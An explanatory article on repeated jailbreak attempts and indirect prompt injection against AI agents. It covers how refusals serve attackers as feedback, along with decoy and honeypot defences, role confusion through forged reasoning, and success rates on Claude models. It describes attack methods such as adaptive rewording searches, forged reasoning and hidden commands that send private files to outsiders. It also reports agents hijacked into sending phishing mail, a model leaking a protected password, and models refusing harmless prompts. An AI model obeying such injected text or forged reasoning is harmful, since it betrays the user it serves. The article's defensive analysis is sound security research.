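# Repeated jailbreak attempts against AI agents: how refusals become feedback, and which defences hold

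## Refusals, jailbreaks and agents that can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a conversation, it produces the next reply. Developers train the models behind commercial products to refuse some requests, such as a request for help breaking into somebody's computer. The refusal is usually a sentence or two in the reply. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it not to do. A user can usually reword a refused request and send it again, so jailbreaking often takes many attempts.

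A single successful jailbreak matters more now that developers build agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their output can cause actions such as running code or sending email. Somebody still has to put a jailbroken chatbot's text to use, but a jailbroken agent may delete a file or send a password itself.

### From text to action

Even inside an agent, the model produces only text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its programmers' guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The programmer gives the model a list of operations, called tools, and describes the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the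 longer text.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, gives the example of an email assistant whose user wants a summary of today's unread mail and a draft reply to each message. The model first emits a tool call requesting today's unread messages. The mail program fetches them, and their full text enters the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes the summary and emits one tool call per draft, and the mail program saves the drafts. The cycle stops when the model's output contains no tool call.

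*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, describes the cycle in terms of the agent's state, meaning all the information available to it at a given moment. The model produces an output from that state, software extracts an action from the output and carries it out, and the result goes into the state for the next round. In the email example, the result contains text written by strangers, which the model then uses like any other text.

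### Three places to stop a malicious request

If somebody tries to make the assistant forward private messages to an outside address, the first obstacle is the model's own refusal. To the surrounding software, this refusal looks like any other reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals as standard text responses.

A classifier, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful, can also cut a reply off partway when it finds a violation. A stop imposed by software outside the model is a block. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a blocked request still returns a normal, successful response, with a field that identifies the policy category behind the stop. Anthropic uses "refusal" for both a block and the model's own decision to decline, which can mislead anyone comparing figures because the two behave differently.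 In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a study of nine production models, Jordan (2026) logged classifier blocks separately when screening prompts, reasoning that nothing said earlier in the conversation can affect them.

The last place for a defence is between the model's tool call and the software that runs it. A permission check there can compare the call with fixed rules, such as whether this agent may write to addresses outside the company or whether the user must confirm first. The wording that persuaded the model does not affect these rules, but how much they catch depends on how specific they are. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not need from attacks that only change the details of a tool call the task needs anyway, and they consider the second kind harder to defend against. For example, an assistant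 that has to send email for its ordinary work will pass a check that covers only whether it may send email, even when the address is wrong.

The final reply, even if it is a refusal, is also a poor guide to whether any of these stops worked during the run. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed jailbreak research on agents and ran tests with two small open models, found that planning, memory and tool use could be unsafe even where the final answer had been filtered successfully.

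### The user and the third party

A user attempting a jailbreak types to the agent directly and reads its replies. If the model refuses, the user sees the full refusal, including any reason the model gave. If the attempt is blocked instead, the user sees whatever the application passes on, which may be a bare error message. A programmer who calls the model directly also receives the policy category.

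The other attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent, but hides instructions in material it will read in order to redirect it. This is an indirect prompt injection, and the text that the attacker wants the model to act on is the payload. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. It adds that the source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text can still steer the agent's behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent, only somewhere to put content, such as the web pages, emails, documents and database records listed in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). To reach an email assistant, an attacker only needs to know the address.

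The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep the two apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the problem may therefore never have the kind of complete fix that databases got. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives much the same diagnosis. In the tests behind CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff planted instructions in the data of simulated workplaces and could frequently get an agent to run an untrusted program, send a user's files to a stranger, or email personalised phishing links to people the user was due to meet. The agent ran on a Claude model from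 October 2024, since superseded, so the tests are better evidence of what a hijacked agent can do than of how often hijacking succeeds today.

A third-party attacker usually sees very little after a failed attempt. He et al. describe a "realistic attacker" who knows neither the user's task nor the defences and cannot watch the session, and an "adaptive attacker" who knows both, sees every input and output, and revises the payload in response. They think the second is unlikely in practice and include it to stress-test their defence. Many real cases probably fall in between. An attacker whose payload asks for an email can check whether one arrives, but if none does, it is hard to tell why. The agent may never have opened the message, the model may have ignored the instruction, or a permission check may have stopped the tool call. However, CAISI found that attacks developed in one simulated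 environment also worked in three others, which suggests that an attacker can do without a detailed view of the target.

The two kinds of attack overlap. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, so hidden text that makes an assistant recommend one restaurant over another would redirect the agent without jailbreaking it. Sometimes the outsider's authority is real. A user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that other people can edit has, in effect, let those people give the orders. He and colleagues exclude that case from their defence's scope.

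### A short history

Attacks that work by repeated querying are older than language models. At a spam conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could be used to defeat another by learning which added words would get a message through. About a decade later, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and by 2020 methods such as HopSkipJump and Square Attack could find those changes using only the classifier's outputs. Automated search for jailbreaks grew quickly in 2023 with systems such as PAIR and TAP, which use one language model to search for inputs that jailbreak another. In the same year, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection against applications built on language models. Test suites for agents followed, including InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. By August 2026, Mia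 and colleagues had catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, with newer work focusing on agents' planning, memory, tools and messages to one another.

### Why the same request can get two answers

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. With scores $z_i$ and a setting $T$ called the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

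$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In most products, the software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one shifts them towards the most likely token. By convention, temperature zero means always taking the most likely token. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen, so two replies that differ in one early word can end up very different. This matters for refusals because earlier research that Jordan cites found safety behaviour concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. With an agent, the differences can also affect the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it looks up the account, and in another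 it recommends passing the case to a human.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this affects refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A second model graded every answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one grade across the twenty runs. Grades varied most where the rules are vague. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind, while grades for requests about self-harm hardly changed. Some of the variation came from the grader rather than the model under test. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a change from refusal to partial compliance counted as much as a change from refusal to full compliance.

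Drawing tokens at random also lowers the overall refusal rate a little. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested models on one set of prompts that they should refuse. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91.0% of them when it always took the most likely token and 88.6% when it drew at random. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 97.0% and 95.9%.

Turning off the randomness does not make the answers fully repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared repeated runs in which the models always took the most likely token, and only 12–58% of the responses were identical. This happens because servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The rounding then differs slightly, which is enough to change a close choice between two tokens. Most of the resulting differences were harmless, but 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts on whether the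 model had refused also flipped.

The evidence for large production models is more limited. Jordan took prompts that six of these models had refused once, excluded the plainly harmful ones, and gave each prompt to the same model four more times in fresh conversations. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model drew both a refusal and some other response. Most of the more than 7,000 prompts in the starting pool were harmless but written to look unsafe, so the result shows that borderline refusals can depend on chance. It does not show how consistently the same models refuse clearly dangerous requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out. Its evidence is an experiment with 100 answers to each of 50 requests, in which every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase. However, some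 of those answers were incoherent, and an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily useful to an attacker.

An agent's runs also vary for reasons that no model setting can remove. The inbox may have new messages, a web page may have changed, or a search may return different documents. Two runs of the same task may therefore start from different text.

### What a refusal leaves open

A model works from the text that an application sends it. In the tool-use loop that Anthropic describes, the application keeps the record of the conversation and resends the earlier messages with every new request. A refusal affects what follows only while it remains in that record.

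A refusal that remains in the conversation seems to help the defender. Jordan reports a study by Singhania and colleagues of attacks spread over several turns in several languages, in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations that opened with a refusal. That comparison is observational, and part of the gap may arise because the requests that drew an early refusal were more blatant. In Jordan's own tests on benchmark prompts, a model that had just refused an unrelated request was also less likely to comply with the next one.

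None of this carries over to a new conversation. The model receives the twentieth attempt as it would have received the first, unless the provider or the application keeps its own record and acts on it. A session can also continue after a block, but Anthropic tells programmers in its guide that they must first remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the history, because otherwise the blocks will continue. This is sensible for the many users who trigger a classifier by accident. According to the same guide, resending an identical request to the same model usually brings another block, so repetition alone helps an attacker less against a classifier than the randomness of model output might suggest.

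A third party can also try again after a failed attempt. An assistant that ignored a payload in Monday's email will still open Tuesday's, and unless somebody has logged the first attempt, nothing connects the two messages.

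## What a refusal tells an attacker

A refusal shows an attacker that a particular wording failed, and sometimes it includes the reason. An attacker who keeps notes can connect Tuesday's email with Monday's, even if the defender's software does not. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), an attacker who reads the response before revising the next attempt "can learn where the defense holds and where it gives way". An attacker who sends the same fixed set of prompts to every target doesn't use that information.

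### Refusals as a search signal

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that most adaptive attacks share. The attacker tries inputs, judges them by how the target responds, and uses the results to revise the next inputs. The attacker can be a person trying one phrasing after another, an automated search, or a language model rewarded for each success through reinforcement learning. The paper argues that a defence is not robust if it fails against any version of this loop, however well it does against a fixed list of attacks.

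Refusals help with the judging step because they show the attacker which candidates failed, with no extra work. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a strict early refusal to a high-quality verifier for the attacker. Its evidence is a sample of 100 attacks on an input filter, made with PAIR, an attack method that rewrites its request based on each reply. The filter stopped 88% of the attacks at the first step, but 36% had succeeded by the third step and all of them by the fifth. However, the sample contains only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the 100% follows from how the sample was chosen. The experiment also had no comparison group of attackers who ignored the replies, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback helped and how much was due to having more tries.

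### Measuring feedback in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, as with a fair coin. An answer that one already expected carries less. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a bare report of success or failure carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit when $p$ is one half, but only about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%.

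An attacker learns little from a long run of identical refusals about which attempt came closer to succeeding. Suppose one wording succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%, and an attacker tries each of them fifty times. The weaker wording will be refused all fifty times in about 61% of cases, and the stronger one in about 36%. An attacker who sees only refusals from both has hardly any reason to prefer either, even though one is twice as likely to work.

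Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure how much richer feedback helps. They write $Z$ for everything the attacker observes in a reply and $T$ for what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether a request will draw a harmful answer. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. If the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, they argue, the number of queries needed is roughly

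$$N \approx \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

so doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries.

They tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's written-out reasoning was visible. These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, since the paper elsewhere puts the saving anywhere from tenfold to a hundredfold. The comparison between types of attack is more convincing. The number of queries fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the information revealed for attacks that used the replies, but not for attacks that kept paraphrasing the request without using them.

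The formula cannot hold in every case. If a reply settled a yes-or-no question, it would carry at most one bit and a single query would be enough, but the formula gives about ten queries when $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the inverse relation than the proof is.

### From internal scores to silence

Internal scores are usually the most informative feedback. Two refused attempts can differ in how likely the model was to give a helpful answer, and an attacker who sees these probabilities can tell which attempt came closer. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine has access to these scores and the rest of the model's internals. Users of a commercial product normally see only text, although some services also return token probabilities. Classifiers also produce scores, and when Nasr and colleagues tested filters, they passed each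 filter's confidence score back to their search program.

A refusal that gives a reason is less exact, but it can still show what blocked the request. If an email assistant replies that it cannot write to addresses outside the company, the user learns that the recipient was the problem and the content may have been fine. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) analyses repeated attacks as a learning process in order to suggest defensive aims, and it lists a system's filters, tool permissions and rate limits among the things an attacker may be learning about. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out that even the choice between "I cannot provide that" and "I don't know" may show whether the model has the information.

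Most explanations from current models are more general than the email example. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time. When a model calls a request harmful, the attacker learns that it recognised the request's purpose, but not which words gave the purpose away.

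Visible reasoning reduced the number of queries most in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. That reasoning was the model's step-by-step working, which can contain far more than the sentence or two of justification in an ordinary refusal, so their figures don't show that explanations in refusals help an attacker more than scores do. None of these studies measured how many bits an explained refusal carries.

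An attacker learns much less from a bare yes or no, although the UK AI Security Institute has found that it can be enough to develop a jailbreak. A third party whose hidden instructions produce no visible result learns even less.

### The attacker's memory

When an agent starts every conversation afresh, an attacker can use what it learned from earlier attempts against a defender that remembers none of them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this imbalance. An attacking language model has up to 15 attempts to make a defending model break a rule, for instance by including a password it should protect in its answer. The defending model gets a new session for each attempt.

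To test how much memory helps an attacker, researchers compared one that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that could see neither, giving each 15 attempts. The attacker with memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the one without memory succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are debatable because the defending model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the gap remains large without them.

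The replies may not explain all of the difference between the two attackers. The attacker with a history also received feedback from the software that scored the contest, which an outsider would not normally see. The other attacker could not see what it had already tried, so it may have repeated itself. The experiment covered only three scenarios, with two models in each role, and the models produced text without running any real tools.

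Much of what the attackers discovered seems to have been specific to their target. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked again in 67% of trials against the original model but in only 12% against other models. If the attackers had found wordings that work on any model, the two figures should have been closer.

When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, with 54 contests in each condition. However, the attacker's instructions still described a defender with no memory. With instructions written for a defender that remembers, the attacker succeeded in 14.8% of contests against that kind of defender and in 3.7% against the kind without memory. Where the instructions matched the defender, then, success fell from 57.4% to 14.8% when the defender had a memory. The instructions clearly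 had a large effect of their own, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of memory.

Outside an experiment, the attacker can often wipe the defender's memory simply by opening a new conversation.

### Vaguer refusals

An obvious remedy is to return the same short refusal every time, without giving a reason. This withholds whatever an explanation would have revealed and can also hide whether the model, a classifier or a permission check stopped the request.

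Fixed refusal wording also makes a model less likely to reveal protected text by accident. In one of Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a credential but later wrote out the protected password while explaining how to encode it. When Jain and colleagues counted protected text anywhere in a reply, including inside refusals, successful attacks on their main benchmark rose from 108 to 152 out of 945. Some of the additional cases were harmless because the model had only repeated text that the attacker supplied.

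A vague refusal is still recognisable as a refusal, so the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked. With an agent, the attacker can also see that an attempt worked when a file disappears or an email arrives, however the agent words its answer. People also seem able to manage with little feedback. Nasr and colleagues report that human attackers found a way through in every case tested, even with limited information about the target and limited feedback from it.

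A provider can also reduce what attackers learn by making the model's replies less random. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, replies leaked less information and attacks needed more queries. They describe 0.3 as outside the usual range for products, and the change would make replies less varied for every user.

Vague refusals mainly hurt honest users, who cannot tell whether to rephrase, add context or give up. Giving reasons may also help in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models whose safety training used refusal statements, reasons for refusing, or both. Training on reasons alone led models to answer more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Because this finding concerns training data, a developer could in principle train on reasons and still show users a short refusal.

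A model can also respond in a way that falls between refusing and complying. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive different responses, defines "partial compliance" as giving general information that relates to the request but that nobody can act on, without explicitly refusing. When the question is about a dangerous subject, an honest user still gets something from this, and an automated attacker has no stock phrase to detect. Partial compliance is hard to apply to actions, because there is no general, harmless version of deleting a particular file.

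### Misleading replies

A defender that cannot hide the yes-or-no signal can try to falsify it. Zhao and colleagues propose a defence, ProAct, that replaces a refusal with a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. A second model writes the decoy from a short summary of the request, and a third checks whether it is convincing. An automated attacker that accepts the decoy stops searching.

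ProAct was tested on six models with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. The average fall in attack success ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which already resisted most of the attacks, to 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Results for the same model varied widely. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57% to 3% on one benchmark, but the rate for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a whole conversation, fell only from 97% to 78% on another. On that second benchmark, about 69% of the successful defences across all the models tested happened because the attack's own judge wrongly scored a decoy as a successful jailbreak.

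These tests favour the defence because GPT-4.1 mini both checked the decoys before ProAct sent them and judged the attackers' results. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by having GPT-5 rate a sample of decoys, which scored 4.52 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request. They did not test an attacker who expects decoys and keeps going after an apparent success. Many decoys are meaningless strings presented as encoded instructions, and a person who tried to decode one would soon notice that it was meaningless.

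ProAct's effect on honest users is also uncertain. It did not change scores on a test of ordinary instruction-following, but ordinary instructions rarely trigger refusals. Jordan's tests showed that production models refuse some harmless prompts that look unsafe. Under ProAct, the people who sent those prompts would get a convincing fake answer instead of a refusal.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating models to draw a suspected attacker into a long, unproductive conversation. Attacks succeeded 6–14% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11–26% for the best of four rival defences. All four protected models are old, and the newest are Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. The attacks came from a prepared set of 100 conversations, and the test described as adaptive used elaborate single prompts. An attacker who knew about the deception and adjusted to it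 would be a harder test. HoneyTrap also cut the system's maximum output from 2.3 replies per second to 1.8. Users' ordinary conversations scored well for helpfulness, but the main results don't include scores for the same models without the defence.

A different kind of deception targets attackers who can see a model's internal scores. *Snare* (2026) plants traps in a model so that a search following its scores moves back and forth without getting closer to a jailbreak. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B stayed at zero even when the attacker knew every trap. The test used a gradient-based search, which calculates how small changes to the input would affect the scores. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable against language models and recommend attacks that work directly on the text, so the result is weaker evidence that the defence would stop other attackers.

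*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of misleading feedback. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that attracts and occupies intruders. Simko and colleagues trained models to prefer useless answers, the honeypots, over usable ones when their safeguards fail. Automated judges flagged 91% of the honeypot answers in the training data as harmful, almost the same share as for genuinely harmful answers. But human raters gave the honeypots an average of 1.50 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.38 for the genuinely harmful answers.

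Simko and colleagues then tested the trained models against several attacks, including one that learned from a judge's scores over many rounds. Averaged over several judges, attack success fell in seven of eight settings, by about 12 percentage points overall. In the eighth, the learning attacker's success rate against a version of Llama 3 that already had another defence rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. The training also gave no consistent protection against an attacker who optimised directly for usable detail. They warn that stronger defences can create a false sense of security, and that interfering with a model's internal workings can have side effects that are hard to predict.

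All these experiments used text answers, where a decoy can pass for the real thing until somebody tries to use it. An agent's decoy would have to be a false report of an action, such as a claim that it had sent an email. An attacker waiting for that email would soon discover the deception, but an honest user whose request the agent had wrongly refused might not check, and would go on believing the email had been sent.

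## Why changing the wording can change the answer

The text a model receives is its only evidence of a user's purpose. If two people ask for the same harmful thing in different words, the model may therefore refuse one and answer the other. Willison (2026) quotes accounts of a disputed case in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one request about insecure code and answered a differently worded one.

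Unlike chance variation between runs, new wording changes how likely each answer is, so the difference remains however often somebody repeats the test.

Sometimes the new wording affects a classifier and not the model. Jordan sent Claude Opus 5 a benchmark of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three-quarters of the rejections.

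Most changes of wording do one of four things: disguise the text of a request, reframe its purpose, claim permission, or divide a task into parts. Disguises exploit gaps in a model's training. Reframing and claims of permission can work because the model cannot check what it reads about the user. When a task is divided, no single request contains the whole purpose.

### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an influential early explanation, which it called "mismatched generalization". A model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection that covers many languages, formats and codes. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore understand a request in a form that never appeared in its safety training, and answer as if that training had not happened.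 In the paper's clearest example, GPT-4 could follow instructions written in a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but it often failed to refuse harmful ones. Wei and colleagues could not see the safety training data, so they inferred that it contained few or no encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. For instance, if a harmful request includes harmless-looking instructions about how to answer, refusing may mean disobeying them. To test this, they reversed the instructions in one such attack on GPT-4. GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to the reversed version, so the original attack had depended on what the instructions asked for, not just on their presence.

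In tests on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing. An attack counted as a success if the answer was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

Wei and colleagues expected that larger models would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because a larger model can interpret more forms of expression that its safety training may not cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter, for example, will miss any disguise that only the model can interpret. The disguises known in 2023 now rarely work on the strongest models, as the Claude tests below show, but the same kind of gap can appear wherever a model receives inputs that its training examples did not cover.

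### Purpose and permission

Many requests are reasonable from one person and harmful from another. A security tester and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock, and either can claim to own it. A model that ignores such claims will refuse honest professionals, but if it believes them all, anyone can get an answer by adding one sentence. The model usually can't check a job title, a contract or another person's consent, so it has to weigh the claim along with the rest of the text.

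Changing a request's stated purpose does not predictably change whether a model refuses it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct. The models refused requests presented as attempts to improve a document 7 percentage points less often than other requests, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways. When researchers rewrote 13 requests to change only the stated goal, from misleading people to improving the document, refusals fell from 44.2% to 41%, a drop within the margin of error.

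Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, made much more difference. That is arguably a different request, since an opinion about misconduct is less useful than help in committing it. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, so a change of wording can change the answer without hiding the misconduct from the model. A model can fail to recognise a harmful purpose, or recognise it and still fail to refuse.

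Claims of authority can even make a model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), four small open models refused more often when researchers added unverifiable claims of authority to requests that were harmless but looked risky. The paper suggests that the models were already close to refusing such requests, and that the added legal context was enough to trigger a refusal. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so it depends on more than the meaning of the claim. In a similar example from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B fully answered a security trainer's request after researchers removed the mention of a competition. Neither result shows that large commercial models respond the same way when people use such claims to get harmful help.

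### Dividing a task

A harmful task may consist of individually harmless steps. An attacker who requests them separately doesn't have to disguise anything or lie about the purpose, because no single request shows what the steps are for. The catalogue by Mia and colleagues includes attacks that split a harmful question across a conversation and others that build a harmful result from a chain of tool operations.

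Harmful requests split into small steps are harder to judge in agents because agents' ordinary work also consists of small steps. Reading files and sending email may be harmful in combination even when neither tool call is unusual.

### Style and authority

An agent also has to work out who wrote each part of its input. Software uses labels called roles to separate the user's messages, tool results, the model's own reasoning and its replies. These roles carry different amounts of authority. A model should treat a user's message as a request, a web page as information, and its own earlier reasoning as conclusions it has already reached.

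Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models often infer a passage's role from how it sounds and give too little weight to the marker that labels it. They tested this by adding forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forgery imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that the model was allowed to help. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models from 2025 gave harmful answers to at most 4% of 313 requests. With it, the rate was 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three.

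The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries whose reasons had nothing to do with safety succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell for every model. In a follow-up on one model, replacing a two-word phrase reduced the success rate from 61% to 42%. The forgeries therefore worked mostly because they sounded like the model's own reasoning.

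These figures come from forged reasoning in users' messages to a chatbot, so they do not measure how often hidden instructions hijack an agent. One outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the forgeries, restyled them and judged the answers. Restyling could have changed something besides style, such as emphasis, although Ye and colleagues have separate evidence from the models' internals.

For that evidence they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They placed identical passages of web text under each role marker, so the probes could learn only what the markers did to the activations. If $h_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, a probe estimates

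$$P(\text{role} \mid h_t)$$

which is the probability that the model is treating that token as, say, its own reasoning. The forgeries averaged 79% on this measure, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. After restyling they averaged 29%. Across 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

The pattern also appeared in agents. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied how the surrounding text described its source. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the probe gave it the lowest "user" scores and 70% when it gave the highest. Falsely describing the command as the user's could thus give it some of the user's authority. This resembles a false claim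 of permission, except that a third party makes the claim and the user never sees it.

By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. They believe these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning but still do not correctly identify its source. If so, the defence has a drawback, because a model that distrusts its real reasoning may stop acting on it. Developers who read the reasoning to find out why a model did something would then learn less from it.

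Later work supports the idea of role confusion but suggests that its cause is more complicated. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models rely on structure that can be imitated as well as on content. When asked who had sent a passage, Gemini 3.6 Flash was often wrong because of false structure but hardly ever because of misleading content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

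Edelman and colleagues also compared how often models carried out a malicious command when it was hidden in a tool result and when it came directly from the user. Claude Opus 5 followed 29.7% of the hidden commands and 28.6% of the direct ones, so hiding the command did not reduce the attacker's success rate. Claude Opus 4.8 followed 22.0% of the hidden commands and 34.8% of the direct ones. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, whereas a real application may filter some out.

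Their explanation resembles the one from 2023. In ordinary training conversations, content, structure and the genuine markers nearly always agree, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. It fails when an attacker makes them disagree. Training a model to resist one kind of disagreement does little to protect it from the other. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, false structure still fooled it most of the time, and training it to resist false structure did not help with misleading content at all.

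Some models may hold usable information about a passage's role and still fail to act on it. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained probes to tell instructions from data, then tested them on examples with the usual formatting reversed. The probes scored about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only the formatting scored 0.51. Ye and colleagues' claim that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one" may therefore be too strong.

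The software around a model always has a record of where each passage came from. Edelman and colleagues used this to build a detector that raises an alarm when a probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words. In their tests, it separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly, but it cannot catch a hidden instruction that does not impersonate anyone.

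### Three Claude models under four kinds of attack

Models that refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request can still comply when an attacker rewords it, and Mia and colleagues recommend measuring responses to plain and reworded requests separately. An evaluation from June 2026, later revised to add a third model, has an unusually large set of results for reworded requests. Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories, from fraud to child safety.

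The automated attacks came from four families. PAIR and TAP are adaptive, and TAP tries several rewordings at once and drops the weak ones. PAP rewrites the request once as a persuasive appeal, and h4rm3l applies fixed disguises such as encoding or splitting the text. The rates below are shares of attempts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
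| One persuasive rewording (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP and PAP together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises (h4rm3l) | 0.2% or less | 0.2% or less | not tested |

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, even in campaigns of about 50,000 attempts. PAIR and TAP accounted for 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. TAP accounted for only 53% of those against Fable 5.1, and the single persuasive rewording produced the rest. The researchers ran PAIR on only part of the list for the two older models and did not run it against Fable 5.1.

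Even the adaptive attacks rarely needed a long search. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step. In the successful examples that the researchers describe, Opus 4.8 accepted a false claim of a professional or protective purpose and then helped. A filter that looks for strange formatting or particular words would find little to flag in such a request.

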